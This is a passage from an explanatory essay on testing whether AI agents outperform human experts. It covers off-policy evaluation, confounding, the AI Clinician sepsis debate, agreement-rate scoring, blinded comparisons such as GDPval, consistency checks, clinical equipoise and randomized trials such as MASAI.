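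weight of a case = the product, over its steps, of (agent's probability of the logged action / practitioners' probability of it)

estimate = the average, over all cases, of weight × outcome

Suppose engineers restart 20 of 100 similar routers, and 18 of those recover. They leave the other 80 alone, and 56 recover. An agent would restart 60 percent of such routers. Each router the engineers restarted then has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each one they left alone has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The agent's estimated recovery rate is (18 × 3 + 56 × 0.5)/100, or 82 percent, compared with 74 percent for the engineers.

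The method becomes less reliable when a task has several steps, because it multiplies the weights from each step. Suppose practitioners choose the agent's preferred action 10 percent of the time at each of five steps. All five choices will match in about 1 in 100,000 logged cases (0.1⁵). If the agent always takes its preferred action, every other case has a weight of zero. A log of a million cases would contain about ten matches, so a different outcome in one of them would change the estimate by about 10 percentage points.

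A log of 20,000 cases would probably contain no matches. If it contained one, and that case went well, its weight of 100,000 would give an estimated success rate of 500 percent. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. This lowers the estimate to 100 percent, but it is still based on one case.

Evaluators can detect the problem by calculating the effective sample size:

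effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Three cases with weights of 8, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 100/66, or about 1.5. Recent medical studies have reported very low effective sample sizes. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluated a computer-generated policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients. That is about 0.2 percent, and the paper cites 10 percent as a common minimum.

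In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested language models' treatment choices for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The main policy had an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. They note that the effective sample size doesn't directly measure the reliability of their second method, which fits a model to the logged outcomes and uses it to predict how the policy would do.

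Fitting a model uses more of the log, but the model has to extrapolate to treatments that similar patients rarely received, and its estimates can be much too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues describe a model-based estimate of about 70 for a sepsis policy, on a scale where 50 would already mean that nobody died. To reach 70, the policy would also have had to cut the average stay in intensive care by more than half.

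### Facts missing from the log

Even a very large log can lead to the wrong conclusion if practitioners acted on something it doesn't record. Suppose engineers can hear whether a router's fan is failing, but nobody logs the sound. They restart most of the routers with severe faults and leave most of the others alone.

| Fault | Restarted | Recovered after restart | Left alone | Recovered without restart |
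|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Severe | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 67 (67%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

Restarting works better for both kinds of fault. But the log contains only the bottom row, where waiting looks better because the engineers restarted the routers in the worst condition. This is called confounding. Importance weighting would estimate an 80 percent recovery rate for an agent that always waits, compared with 73.5 percent for the engineers. On these 200 routers, the agent would achieve 65 percent. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

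If the log included the sound of the fan, an evaluator could compare restarting with waiting separately for each kind of fault. However, no statistical test can prove that a log contains every such fact. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking practitioners whether anything important is missing. Interviews like those that drew out the nurses' unwritten cues could serve this purpose. Assigning cases to practitioners more or less at random, as the radiologists' hospitals did, also helps an evaluator compare practitioners, but each practitioner still chooses which of their cases to treat.

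### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn better treatment from medical records is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). It describes a system that, every four hours, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give patients with sepsis.

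The researchers used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one US hospital. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, then used part of the records to estimate how each combination changed a patient's chances of moving from one state to another. From these estimates, an algorithm found the dosing rule that led to the best simulated survival. The team repeated the process 500 times with different groupings and kept the rule with the best cautious estimate from importance weighting.

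They then evaluated the chosen rule on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. On a scale where survival counts as +100 and death as −100, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. On a simple reading of that scale, the rule would have lowered the death rate from about 22 percent to about 8 percent. That would be a surprisingly large improvement for a disease in which, according to the paper, every attempt to develop new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

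Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's five developers, had shown a few months earlier why this evidence is weak. Using a similar system and much of the same data, they found the same pattern for a rule that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Since most recommended doses were small, the patients whose doses were far from the recommended ones were usually the sickest.

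The importance weights were not reassuring either. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned rule recommended. Those 25 had stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a rule that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. By one estimate, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy, because the only patients who counted toward that policy's score had been well enough to go without either treatment.

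The recommendations were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their sorting of patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting rules matched the first rule only about 26 percent of the time.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a policy of never treating patients had also outscored the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's own results. They argued that the evaluation gave almost no weight to cases where the system disagreed with the doctor, so it barely tested the system on hard cases. They also criticized the four-hour periods, because a patient's blood pressure can crash, respond to a vasopressor and return to normal within one period. The record may then seem to show a patient with normal blood pressure who needed the drug.

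*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) replies to Jeter and colleagues. It agrees that the system was nowhere near ready for patients, but objects that they had tested a different model on a much smaller group and had drawn conclusions from one unusual patient. It also says that the healthy-patient problem couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them.

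This reply shows that the AI Clinician wasn't a disguised version of never treating anyone, but a milder form of the same bias could remain. With unlimited data, a few very sick patients would match the system's advice through a long stay, and their huge weights would make up for their rarity. A real log may contain no such patients, which leaves only the short and easy stays. Komorowski and colleagues also noted that, in more than two-thirds of the states, over 5 percent of clinicians had taken the recommended action. That may be enough to study a single dose, but a sequence of five doses, each chosen 5 percent of the time, would occur in only about 1 in 3 million cases.

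A prospective test, in which the system advises on new patients, would not rely on old records. According to Syfrah, the developers first ran the AI Clinician in "shadow mode," showing its advice to off-duty doctors, and then planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists an expected enrollment of 64, which is too few to show whether the advice saves lives. The trial's status is unknown, and the entry was last updated in February 2023.

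The AI Clinician generally advised giving less fluid and more vasopressor. More recently, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned emergency patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, to that approach or to more fluid and later vasopressors. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of the hospital. This result makes a large benefit from the general approach unlikely, though the trial didn't test the AI Clinician itself, which adjusted doses for each patient.

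### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a more careful study of a narrower question. Doctors usually start septic shock patients on a vasopressor called norepinephrine and may later add a second one, vasopressin. The study used records of 3,608 patients in California to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin. Each hour, the system decided only whether to start it, instead of choosing among 25 combinations of doses.

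The researchers tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87 percent of them, whereas doctors had given it to 31 percent. It also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine than doctors had. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in the hospital were 19 percent lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule.

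Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured confounder could explain the result if it were associated with a 46 percent increase in both mortality and the likelihood of following the rule. By the same formula, increases of about 27 percent would be enough to leave the result statistically unclear. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates missing from the data, including antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. An attentive team might give antibiotics, control the source and start vasopressin sooner, so its patients could do better even if the vasopressin made no difference.

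The researchers also checked whether following the rule predicted death in odd-numbered or even-numbered hours, where there should be no effect. They found no statistically clear link. But the estimated odds ratio was 1.17, not much closer to 1 than the main result of 0.81, and the uncertainty was large, so this check could easily have missed a bias large enough to matter.

The result also depended on how the researchers set up the problem. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour instead of one-hour periods, or when they weighted each part of the score equally. Murray and colleagues add that the apparent benefit was larger than earlier trials suggest. In those trials, vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by an estimated 5 percent, but the results were also compatible with no benefit.

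No published trial has tested the rule prospectively, but researchers are testing earlier vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes a comparison between starting it when norepinephrine reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and starting it at 0.4. The rule's typical starting point was 0.20, and the doctors' was 0.37. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and July 2026 as the date for completing the main measurements. If starting earlier turns out to be no better, the rule probably looked better in the records than it was.

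### Choosing which outcome to count

An agent trained on outcomes pursues whatever outcome its developer chose, so a poor choice can do harm even with perfect data. Jeter and colleagues wanted the AI Clinician to be rewarded for keeping patients' blood pressure in a healthy range, since the treatments act on blood pressure within minutes or hours. Komorowski and colleagues replied that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen survival, and that survival is what patients care about.

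Survival matters more than blood pressure, but it is known only long after most of the doses, so it is weak evidence about any one dose. Blood pressure gives quick feedback on a dose, but improving the reading may not help the patient.

The vasopressin study combined the two kinds of outcome. Its scoring took away 20 points for a death and added 1 point each time the norepinephrine dose fell, so 20 dose reductions would roughly cancel one death. Murray and colleagues warn that small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. A developer can check for this by totaling each patient's score and seeing whether any patients who died scored higher than patients who lived.

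The bail study had a similar difficulty. An algorithm that prevents missed court dates may look more skilled than a judge only because the judge was also trying to prevent violence or to keep a parent at home. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore stress that an evaluator must specify everything the decision is meant to achieve.

A better outcome can also show what experts have overlooked. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on a scale developed decades ago in British populations. Black patients in the United States tend to report more knee pain than white patients with the same X-ray grade. One possible explanation is that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

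In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' own reports of pain from their knee X-rays. The model's predictions accounted for 43 percent of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, compared with 9 percent for radiologists' grades, so the X-rays contained information about pain that the grades left out.

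A model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have left out the same information. An evaluator who used those grades as the target would have missed the problem, because they would have given that model a high score and marked the pain model wrong wherever it detected something the grading scale ignored.

The result doesn't show which patients should have surgery. A feature of an X-ray may predict pain without causing it, and an operation may not relieve pain even when the knee is its source. To learn which patients surgery helps, researchers would have to compare similar patients who did and did not have it, and they would again face the problem of missing outcomes. Patients' reports of pain are also imperfect, but they are a more direct measure of whether a treatment relieves pain than a radiologist's grade is.

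### Logs of language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents also want to evaluate a new agent from old logs, because running it on live systems costs money and can do damage. Importance weighting is especially hard to use here because the tasks can take many steps and each action is a piece of text. Two agents may give the same command in different words, so the new agent may assign a tiny probability to the exact wording in the log even though it would have done the same thing.

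In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoid the weights by training a simulator on the logs. The simulator uses the history so far and the agent's latest action to generate what the agent would see next, such as a new web page. The agent and simulator alternate until the task ends. A separate part of the system predicts the reward at each step, and the agent's estimated performance is the average total reward over many simulated attempts.

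Earlier simulators wrote each observation one word fragment at a time, so an early mistake could spoil the rest of the page. The new one generates the whole observation at once in compressed form. Liu and colleagues report that it ranked agents accurately on several kinds of task. But errors can still build up from one step to the next, and the simulator has little relevant data when a new agent does something that no agent in the log tried. For now, a developer could reasonably use such a method to decide which agents are worth testing live, but should be more cautious about using it to approve one.

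Logs of AI agents have one advantage over logs of human work, which is that a developer can store every input the agent had when it acted, so nothing like the fan noise has to go unrecorded. The human engineers' log omits that noise, so even an excellent simulator trained on that log will wrongly learn that waiting is better than restarting.

### Good decisions with bad results

The outcome of a single case is weak evidence of whether the decision was right. Suppose restarting a certain kind of router works 90 percent of the time and waiting works 80 percent of the time. If an evaluator compares one restart with one wait, the restart will look better only 18 percent of the time. Waiting will look better 8 percent of the time, and the rest will be ties. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the evaluator would need about 200 reasonably similar cases of each.

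Practitioners should not automatically lose credit for a case that went badly, and an agent should not gain credit for a reckless action that happened to work. When disasters are rare, even thousands of cases may be too few to reveal a risky practice. An agent that skips a backup before every software update will have an excellent record until an update fails, so an evaluator should penalize the skipped backup whether or not the update succeeds.

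An evaluator may also stop measuring before slow effects appear. Restarting a router every night might prevent outages this month but wear out the hardware within two years. The vasopressin study followed patients only until they left the hospital or died there, and had no data on how well the survivors could think or function later. If a treatment saves lives but leaves more people disabled, such a study would show only the lives saved.

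Some harms are never logged. A customer who gives up and changes providers may look like a customer with no further complaints. A trial can also miss a harm if its researchers count only one outcome. Patients in the two groups in Peake and colleagues' trial spent the same median number of days alive and out of the hospital, but 5.0 percent of those who got more fluid developed fluid in the lungs, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. The researchers knew this because they had decided in advance to look for it. Before scoring an agent on outcomes, a developer should ask practitioners and the people they serve which harms might go unrecorded, and start recording them.

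## Testing whether an agent exceeds the experts

A developer who claims that an agent outperforms the experts usually offers a score as evidence. The agent and several practitioners answer the same cases, an evaluator compares their answers with the majority label, and the agent scores as well as or better than the practitioners. How much this proves depends on how often the experts who labeled the cases agreed with one another.

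### What an expert can expect to score

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, treat each answer as the toss of a biased coin. If 60 percent of similarly trained experts choose the majority's answer in a case, another expert will choose it with a probability of 0.6. Over many cases, this gives a simple rule:

expected accuracy = agreement rate

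On 100 cases with an agreement rate of 60 percent, a perfectly competent expert should match about 60 labels and has about a 0.002 percent chance of matching 80 or more. With an agreement rate of 90 percent, that chance rises to 99 percent. Someone who flipped a coin would match about 50 labels in either set, which is about 40 fewer than the expert at 90 percent agreement but only about 10 fewer at 60 percent.

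Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had labeled each X-ray for 12 conditions, and three others had read the same X-rays. The team scored those three and several AI models against the majority label of the five. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 3 on two of the conditions. F1 combines precision and recall, and accuracy is the share of labels that match the majority.

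| Condition and vote | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, all | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 81% | 75% |
| Enlarged heart, 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 66% | 63% |
| Enlarged heart, 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 98% | 91% |
| Tubes and other devices, all | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% |
| Tubes and other devices, 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
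| Tubes and other devices, 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |

On enlarged hearts, the overall gap in F1 was 0.02, which looks like parity. Where all five radiologists agreed, it was 0.35.

The second figure is less reliable than it looks because only about 6 of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The published scores imply that Gemini found about 4 of the 6 and raised about 13 false alarms on the rest, compared with about 2 for a typical radiologist. Its accuracy on these easy X-rays was only 7 points lower, close to its 6-point deficit overall. The result for devices is better evidence because nearly half of the 345 unanimous X-rays showed a device. Gemini trailed by 26 points in accuracy on the unanimous X-rays and by only 5 in the three-to-two cases.

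Elangovan and colleagues advise evaluators to report results separately for each agreement rate, especially when the overall score is below 80 percent. Evaluators should also give the number of cases in each group, the number of experts who labeled each case, and the share of positive cases. This helps prevent a weak agent from passing as an expert, but it can't identify an agent that is better than the experts, because the majority label still counts as the right answer.

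### The hundred cases by agreement rate

In the invented example of a hundred cases, the perfect agent matches the majority label in 85 cases and a typical practitioner in 82. Reporting by agreement rate gives more detail. The last column adds another agent, which departs from the majority as often as the perfect agent does, but only when the majority is right.

| Vote | Cases | Typical practitioner | Perfect agent | Contrary agent |
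|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 30 | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3–2 | 30 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All | 100 | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| Right action | | 77.8% | 100% | 70% |

The perfect agent and the contrary agent have identical scores at every agreement rate, although the perfect agent is right in all 100 cases and the contrary agent in only 70. In the three-to-two cases, neither is distinguishable from an ordinary practitioner. Each agent disagrees with the majority 15 times, and every disagreement looks like an error until someone learns the outcome.

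An evaluator with limited time should therefore start with the cases where the agent departs from the majority. If only two actions are possible, either the agent or the majority is right in each case. An agent no better than the majority would be right in about half of them, and the chance of it being right in 12 or more of the 15 by luck is less than 2 percent.

### Blinded comparisons

When outcomes aren't available, an evaluator can still use a blinded comparison, which doesn't require deciding the correct answer in advance. Experts see the agent's work and a practitioner's work on the same task and choose the better one without knowing which is which.

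The best-known example is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

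In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons. By April 2026, the figure was 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The human expert's work therefore beat GPT-5.5's about 15 percent of the time. Because a tie doesn't show that a model is better than the expert, it is better to look at wins and losses separately. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard lists wins alone.

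Less evidence is available for the newest models. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, October 2026). Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* does cover recent models, and Claude Opus 5.5 led it in late November 2026 with a rating of 1,866. But these are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models with one another. Opus 5.5's lead of 136 points over Claude Opus 5 means its work should win about 69 percent of comparisons with the older model's. The leaderboard lists no humans, so it can't show how either model compares with a professional.

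Disagreement among graders also pushes an agent's measured win rate toward 50 percent. GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. If ties were not allowed and all graders were equally accurate, each would pick the better work about 82 percent of the time. An agent whose work was better on every task would then win only 82 percent of comparisons, and one whose work was better on 60 percent of tasks would win about 56 percent.

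Blinding is also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the writing, and they acknowledge that graders may have recognized some models by their style. Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A single win rate also combines appearance with accuracy. Claude did particularly well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy.

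GDPval compares a model's work with one professional's, so a high win rate shows that the model usually beats a typical expert, but not that it would beat the best expert or a panel. The tasks come with complete instructions and leave out work that depends on unwritten knowledge or on talking to colleagues.

Nor can blinding remove a belief that the graders share, such as the school doctors' theory about tonsils.

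### Letting experts read the agent's reasons

Experts may reject a good action because they haven't thought of the reason for it. An evaluator can ask for their verdict on the action alone, show them the agent's reasons, and ask again.

A study of people's judgments provides some evidence that second looks help. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), researchers scored proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement with other researchers was 53 percent before the discussion and 68 percent afterward, but the second figure covers only judgments the researchers were strongly confident in. Part of the increase comes from dropping the less confident judgments. But the transcripts also showed that some disagreements arose only because someone had misread a proposal, which a discussion can correct.

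A language model can also argue well for a bad action. An evaluator can test how easily reviewers are persuaded by mixing in actions known to be wrong, each with an equally polished argument. If reviewers accept many of these, their approval of the agent's other departures from the majority is weak evidence that those departures are correct. Reviewers should also see the best argument for the majority's action, since otherwise they read only one side.

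### Consistency checks

Some errors are visible even when nobody knows the right answer, because the agent's answers contradict each other. If an agent gives a router a 30 percent chance of failing today and a 20 percent chance of failing this week, at least one figure is wrong. The agent should also make the same decision when someone renames the router or lists the same alarms in a different order.

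Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine stronger than any human player gave equivalent positions very different evaluations. They also found that an AI system making bail decisions would sometimes release a defendant only if the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

The chess result shows that failing a check does not disprove superiority, because an agent can make some glaring errors and still make fewer errors than people do. Passing is only weak evidence of superiority, since an agent can be consistently wrong, like the engineer who always judged urgency by a router's age. The checks are most useful for finding faults to repair. Practitioners should take them as well, because without their results we can't tell whether the agent's failure rate is high.

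### Move 37

In March 2016, the Google DeepMind program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised professional commentators, and one thought at first that it might be a mistake. According to AlphaGo's model of human play, the chance that a person would choose the move was about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

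A test of imitation would have penalized the move severely. The behavioral cloning loss is 0.22 for a move with a probability of 80 percent and 9.2 for one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Scoring against the majority label would also have marked the move wrong, and a blinded panel might have agreed if it had voted before the game ended.

But some of AlphaGo's strange moves were mistakes. In the fourth game, Lee found a brilliant and improbable move, and AlphaGo responded with several odd, bad moves and lost. An evaluator who had decided after move 37, two games earlier, to trust whatever AlphaGo did would have wrongly approved those moves.

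One win can't show that a particular move was right, since a strong player can win despite a weak move. The program's overall record is better evidence. AlphaGo won the match four games to one, and a later version won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Such a record is unusually easy to collect in Go, because every game ends with a clear result and a program can play as many games as its developers like.

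### Research choices scored by results

An evaluator can also measure the results of choosing which experiments to run, though this seems much less like a game. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and adapting an existing model. The system under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate coding agent did the programming for everyone, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison.

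Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard. Models were then compared by how much computing time they needed:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time to reach the same score

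If an expert reaches a score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The whole interval is above 1, which is good evidence that the model used its experiments more efficiently than the experts. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it attempted, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so the model may have no real advantage.

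Jaffe and Sherburn compared a model's average over six runs with the best human attempt, which made the test harder for the model. They also scored the final results on data that neither the models nor the experts could see, and checked the runs for cheating. But the two or three people who attempted each task may not have included anyone close to the best in the field.

A more important limit is that every task came with a quick, reliable measure of progress, which people doing real research often have to invent for themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not attempted the harder version, so the lower figure probably understates the model's performance relative to theirs. The experts were also better at telling a real improvement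 from luck. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

TASTE, a separate benchmark from TasteVal, scores models by whether they prefer the same research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 matched 60 percent of the benchmark's 92 labels, compared with an estimated 77 percent for the researchers, and Opus 5 was close to chance. The two benchmarks cover different work, so Opus 5 could well be good at running experiments and poor at judging safety proposals. But because TASTE measures agreement with the researchers, a model that judged proposals better than they did could not have shown it there. On TasteVal, a model can get credit for a choice that every expert would have advised against.

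### Why disagreement permits a trial

In live work, the most convincing test is a randomized trial that randomly assigns each case to the agent or a practitioner. Random assignment keeps the harder cases from going mostly to one side. The trial also records what happened after the agent's own actions, whereas in off-policy estimates this is inferred from old logs.

Randomization raises an ethical problem in medicine because a doctor is supposed to give each patient the best available treatment. An older standard allowed a trial only if the doctor had no preference between the treatments. Few doctors are that neutral, and the first few results would give even them a preference.

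The philosopher Benjamin Freedman offered a better answer in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987). He argued that whether a trial is ethical depends on the state of opinion in the profession as a whole. If informed experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better, there is *clinical equipoise*, and a trial is permissible. Even a doctor who firmly favors one treatment can enroll patients, because responsible colleagues favor the other. The trial should also be large and careful enough that its result could settle the dispute.

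Disagreement that makes a majority label unreliable can therefore also justify a trial whose result would replace the label, provided the patients consent. An audit like the one on stroke treatment, in which clinicians judged the same 41 patients, helps show where equipoise exists. Among the hundred cases, those where the experts split three to two are the natural candidates for a trial. A split caused by missing facts or carelessness would not count, because Freedman meant disagreement among people who know the evidence.

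Some ethicists reject the whole approach. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in 2003 that it confuses research with treatment, and that researchers' real duty is to avoid exploiting the people they study. Their view would allow some trials that Freedman's would not.

Equipoise is hardest to establish for an agent's most original actions, because if no expert would defend an action, there is no disagreement to justify testing it on patients. The review of reasons can also help here, since an agent with a good argument may persuade some experts that its action deserves a trial. If the agent persuades none of them, a developer can still test the action in a simulator, or where a mistake is harmless and easy to undo. For example, a network team can try an unusual restart procedure on a spare router.

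A trial can also be smaller if it randomizes only the disputed cases. For example, if the agent and the engineers choose differently in 20 percent of cases, and in those cases the agent's action works 90 percent of the time and the engineers' 65 percent, the agent's overall success rate is only 5 points higher, perhaps 85 percent against 80. Detecting that difference by randomizing every case would take about 1,800 cases. If the agent and an engineer each record a choice first, and the trial randomizes whose choice to follow only when they differ, about 80 disputed cases should be enough, or about 400 cases in all.

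### Trials in medical care

Most comparisons of AI with physicians do not test live care. NOHARM, for example, scored written plans against specialists' ratings. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight prominent studies from 2024 to 2026, and the AI scored higher than physicians in all of them. But most used written cases or actors playing patients, and none randomly assigned real patients to care with or without AI.

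A trial should test an agent in the way people will actually use it. On six written cases in one of those studies, physicians scored 74 percent alone and 76 percent with GPT-4's help, while GPT-4 scored 92 percent by itself. An agent that outperforms physicians may still do little for patients if physicians ignore its advice.

The MASAI trial in Sweden, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

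The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and which the earlier screening may have missed.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if the whole confidence interval was below 1.20, which it was. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1, but AI did reduce the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

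The higher sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening caught) is encouraging but needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help distinguish between them. The trial tested radiologists working with an AI system, so it can't show how the system would perform alone.

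There is less evidence on language models in live care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o read clinicians' notes during visits and warned them about possible mistakes. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits.

Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. At follow-up, 3.8 percent of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. So the tool brought clinicians closer to what the reviewers considered good care, but it is unclear whether patients recovered any better. Most patients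 in primary care get better anyway, so finding out would take a very large trial.

### A procedure for testing a claim of superiority

The cheaper and safer tests come first, so that an agent with obvious faults never reaches a trial.

1. **Write down the claim.** Say which decisions it covers, which outcome counts, and whom the agent is supposed to beat. Outperforming the average engineer on the night shift is a much weaker claim than outperforming the best engineer or a panel of five. Fix all of this before seeing any results.
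2. **Collect new cases.** Sample them from the agent's future workload, and make sure that none were in its training data. Give the agent and the practitioners the same information, or record what each side could see.
3. **Get several independent judgments of each case.** Repeat some cases to measure occasion noise. Ask practitioners which other actions they would defend.
4. **Report the agent's agreement with the majority separately for each agreement rate.** Include the number of cases in each group. If the agent often departs from unanimous experts, find out why before going further.
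5. **Investigate the departures.** Add any missing facts, run the consistency checks, and have experts compare the two actions blind, both before and after reading the reasons for each.
6. **Run the agent in shadow mode.** It records what it would do in live cases but does not act. Where the outcome reveals which action was right, as when a router fails after everyone decided to wait, count how often the agent was right when it differed from the practitioners.
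7. **Randomize the disputed cases in which experts honestly disagree.** Calculate the number of cases in advance, choose the harms to watch for, and agree on what would stop the trial early.
8. **Limit the conclusion to what the trial tested.** A result for one kind of fault on one network does not cover the others, and a new version of the agent needs at least the earlier steps again.

A developer may have to stop partway because outcomes take years to appear or a trial would be too dangerous, and should then make a weaker claim. An agent that has passed only the first five steps may have good reasons for departing from expert practice and may have impressed reviewers, but nobody yet knows whether its departures lead to better results.
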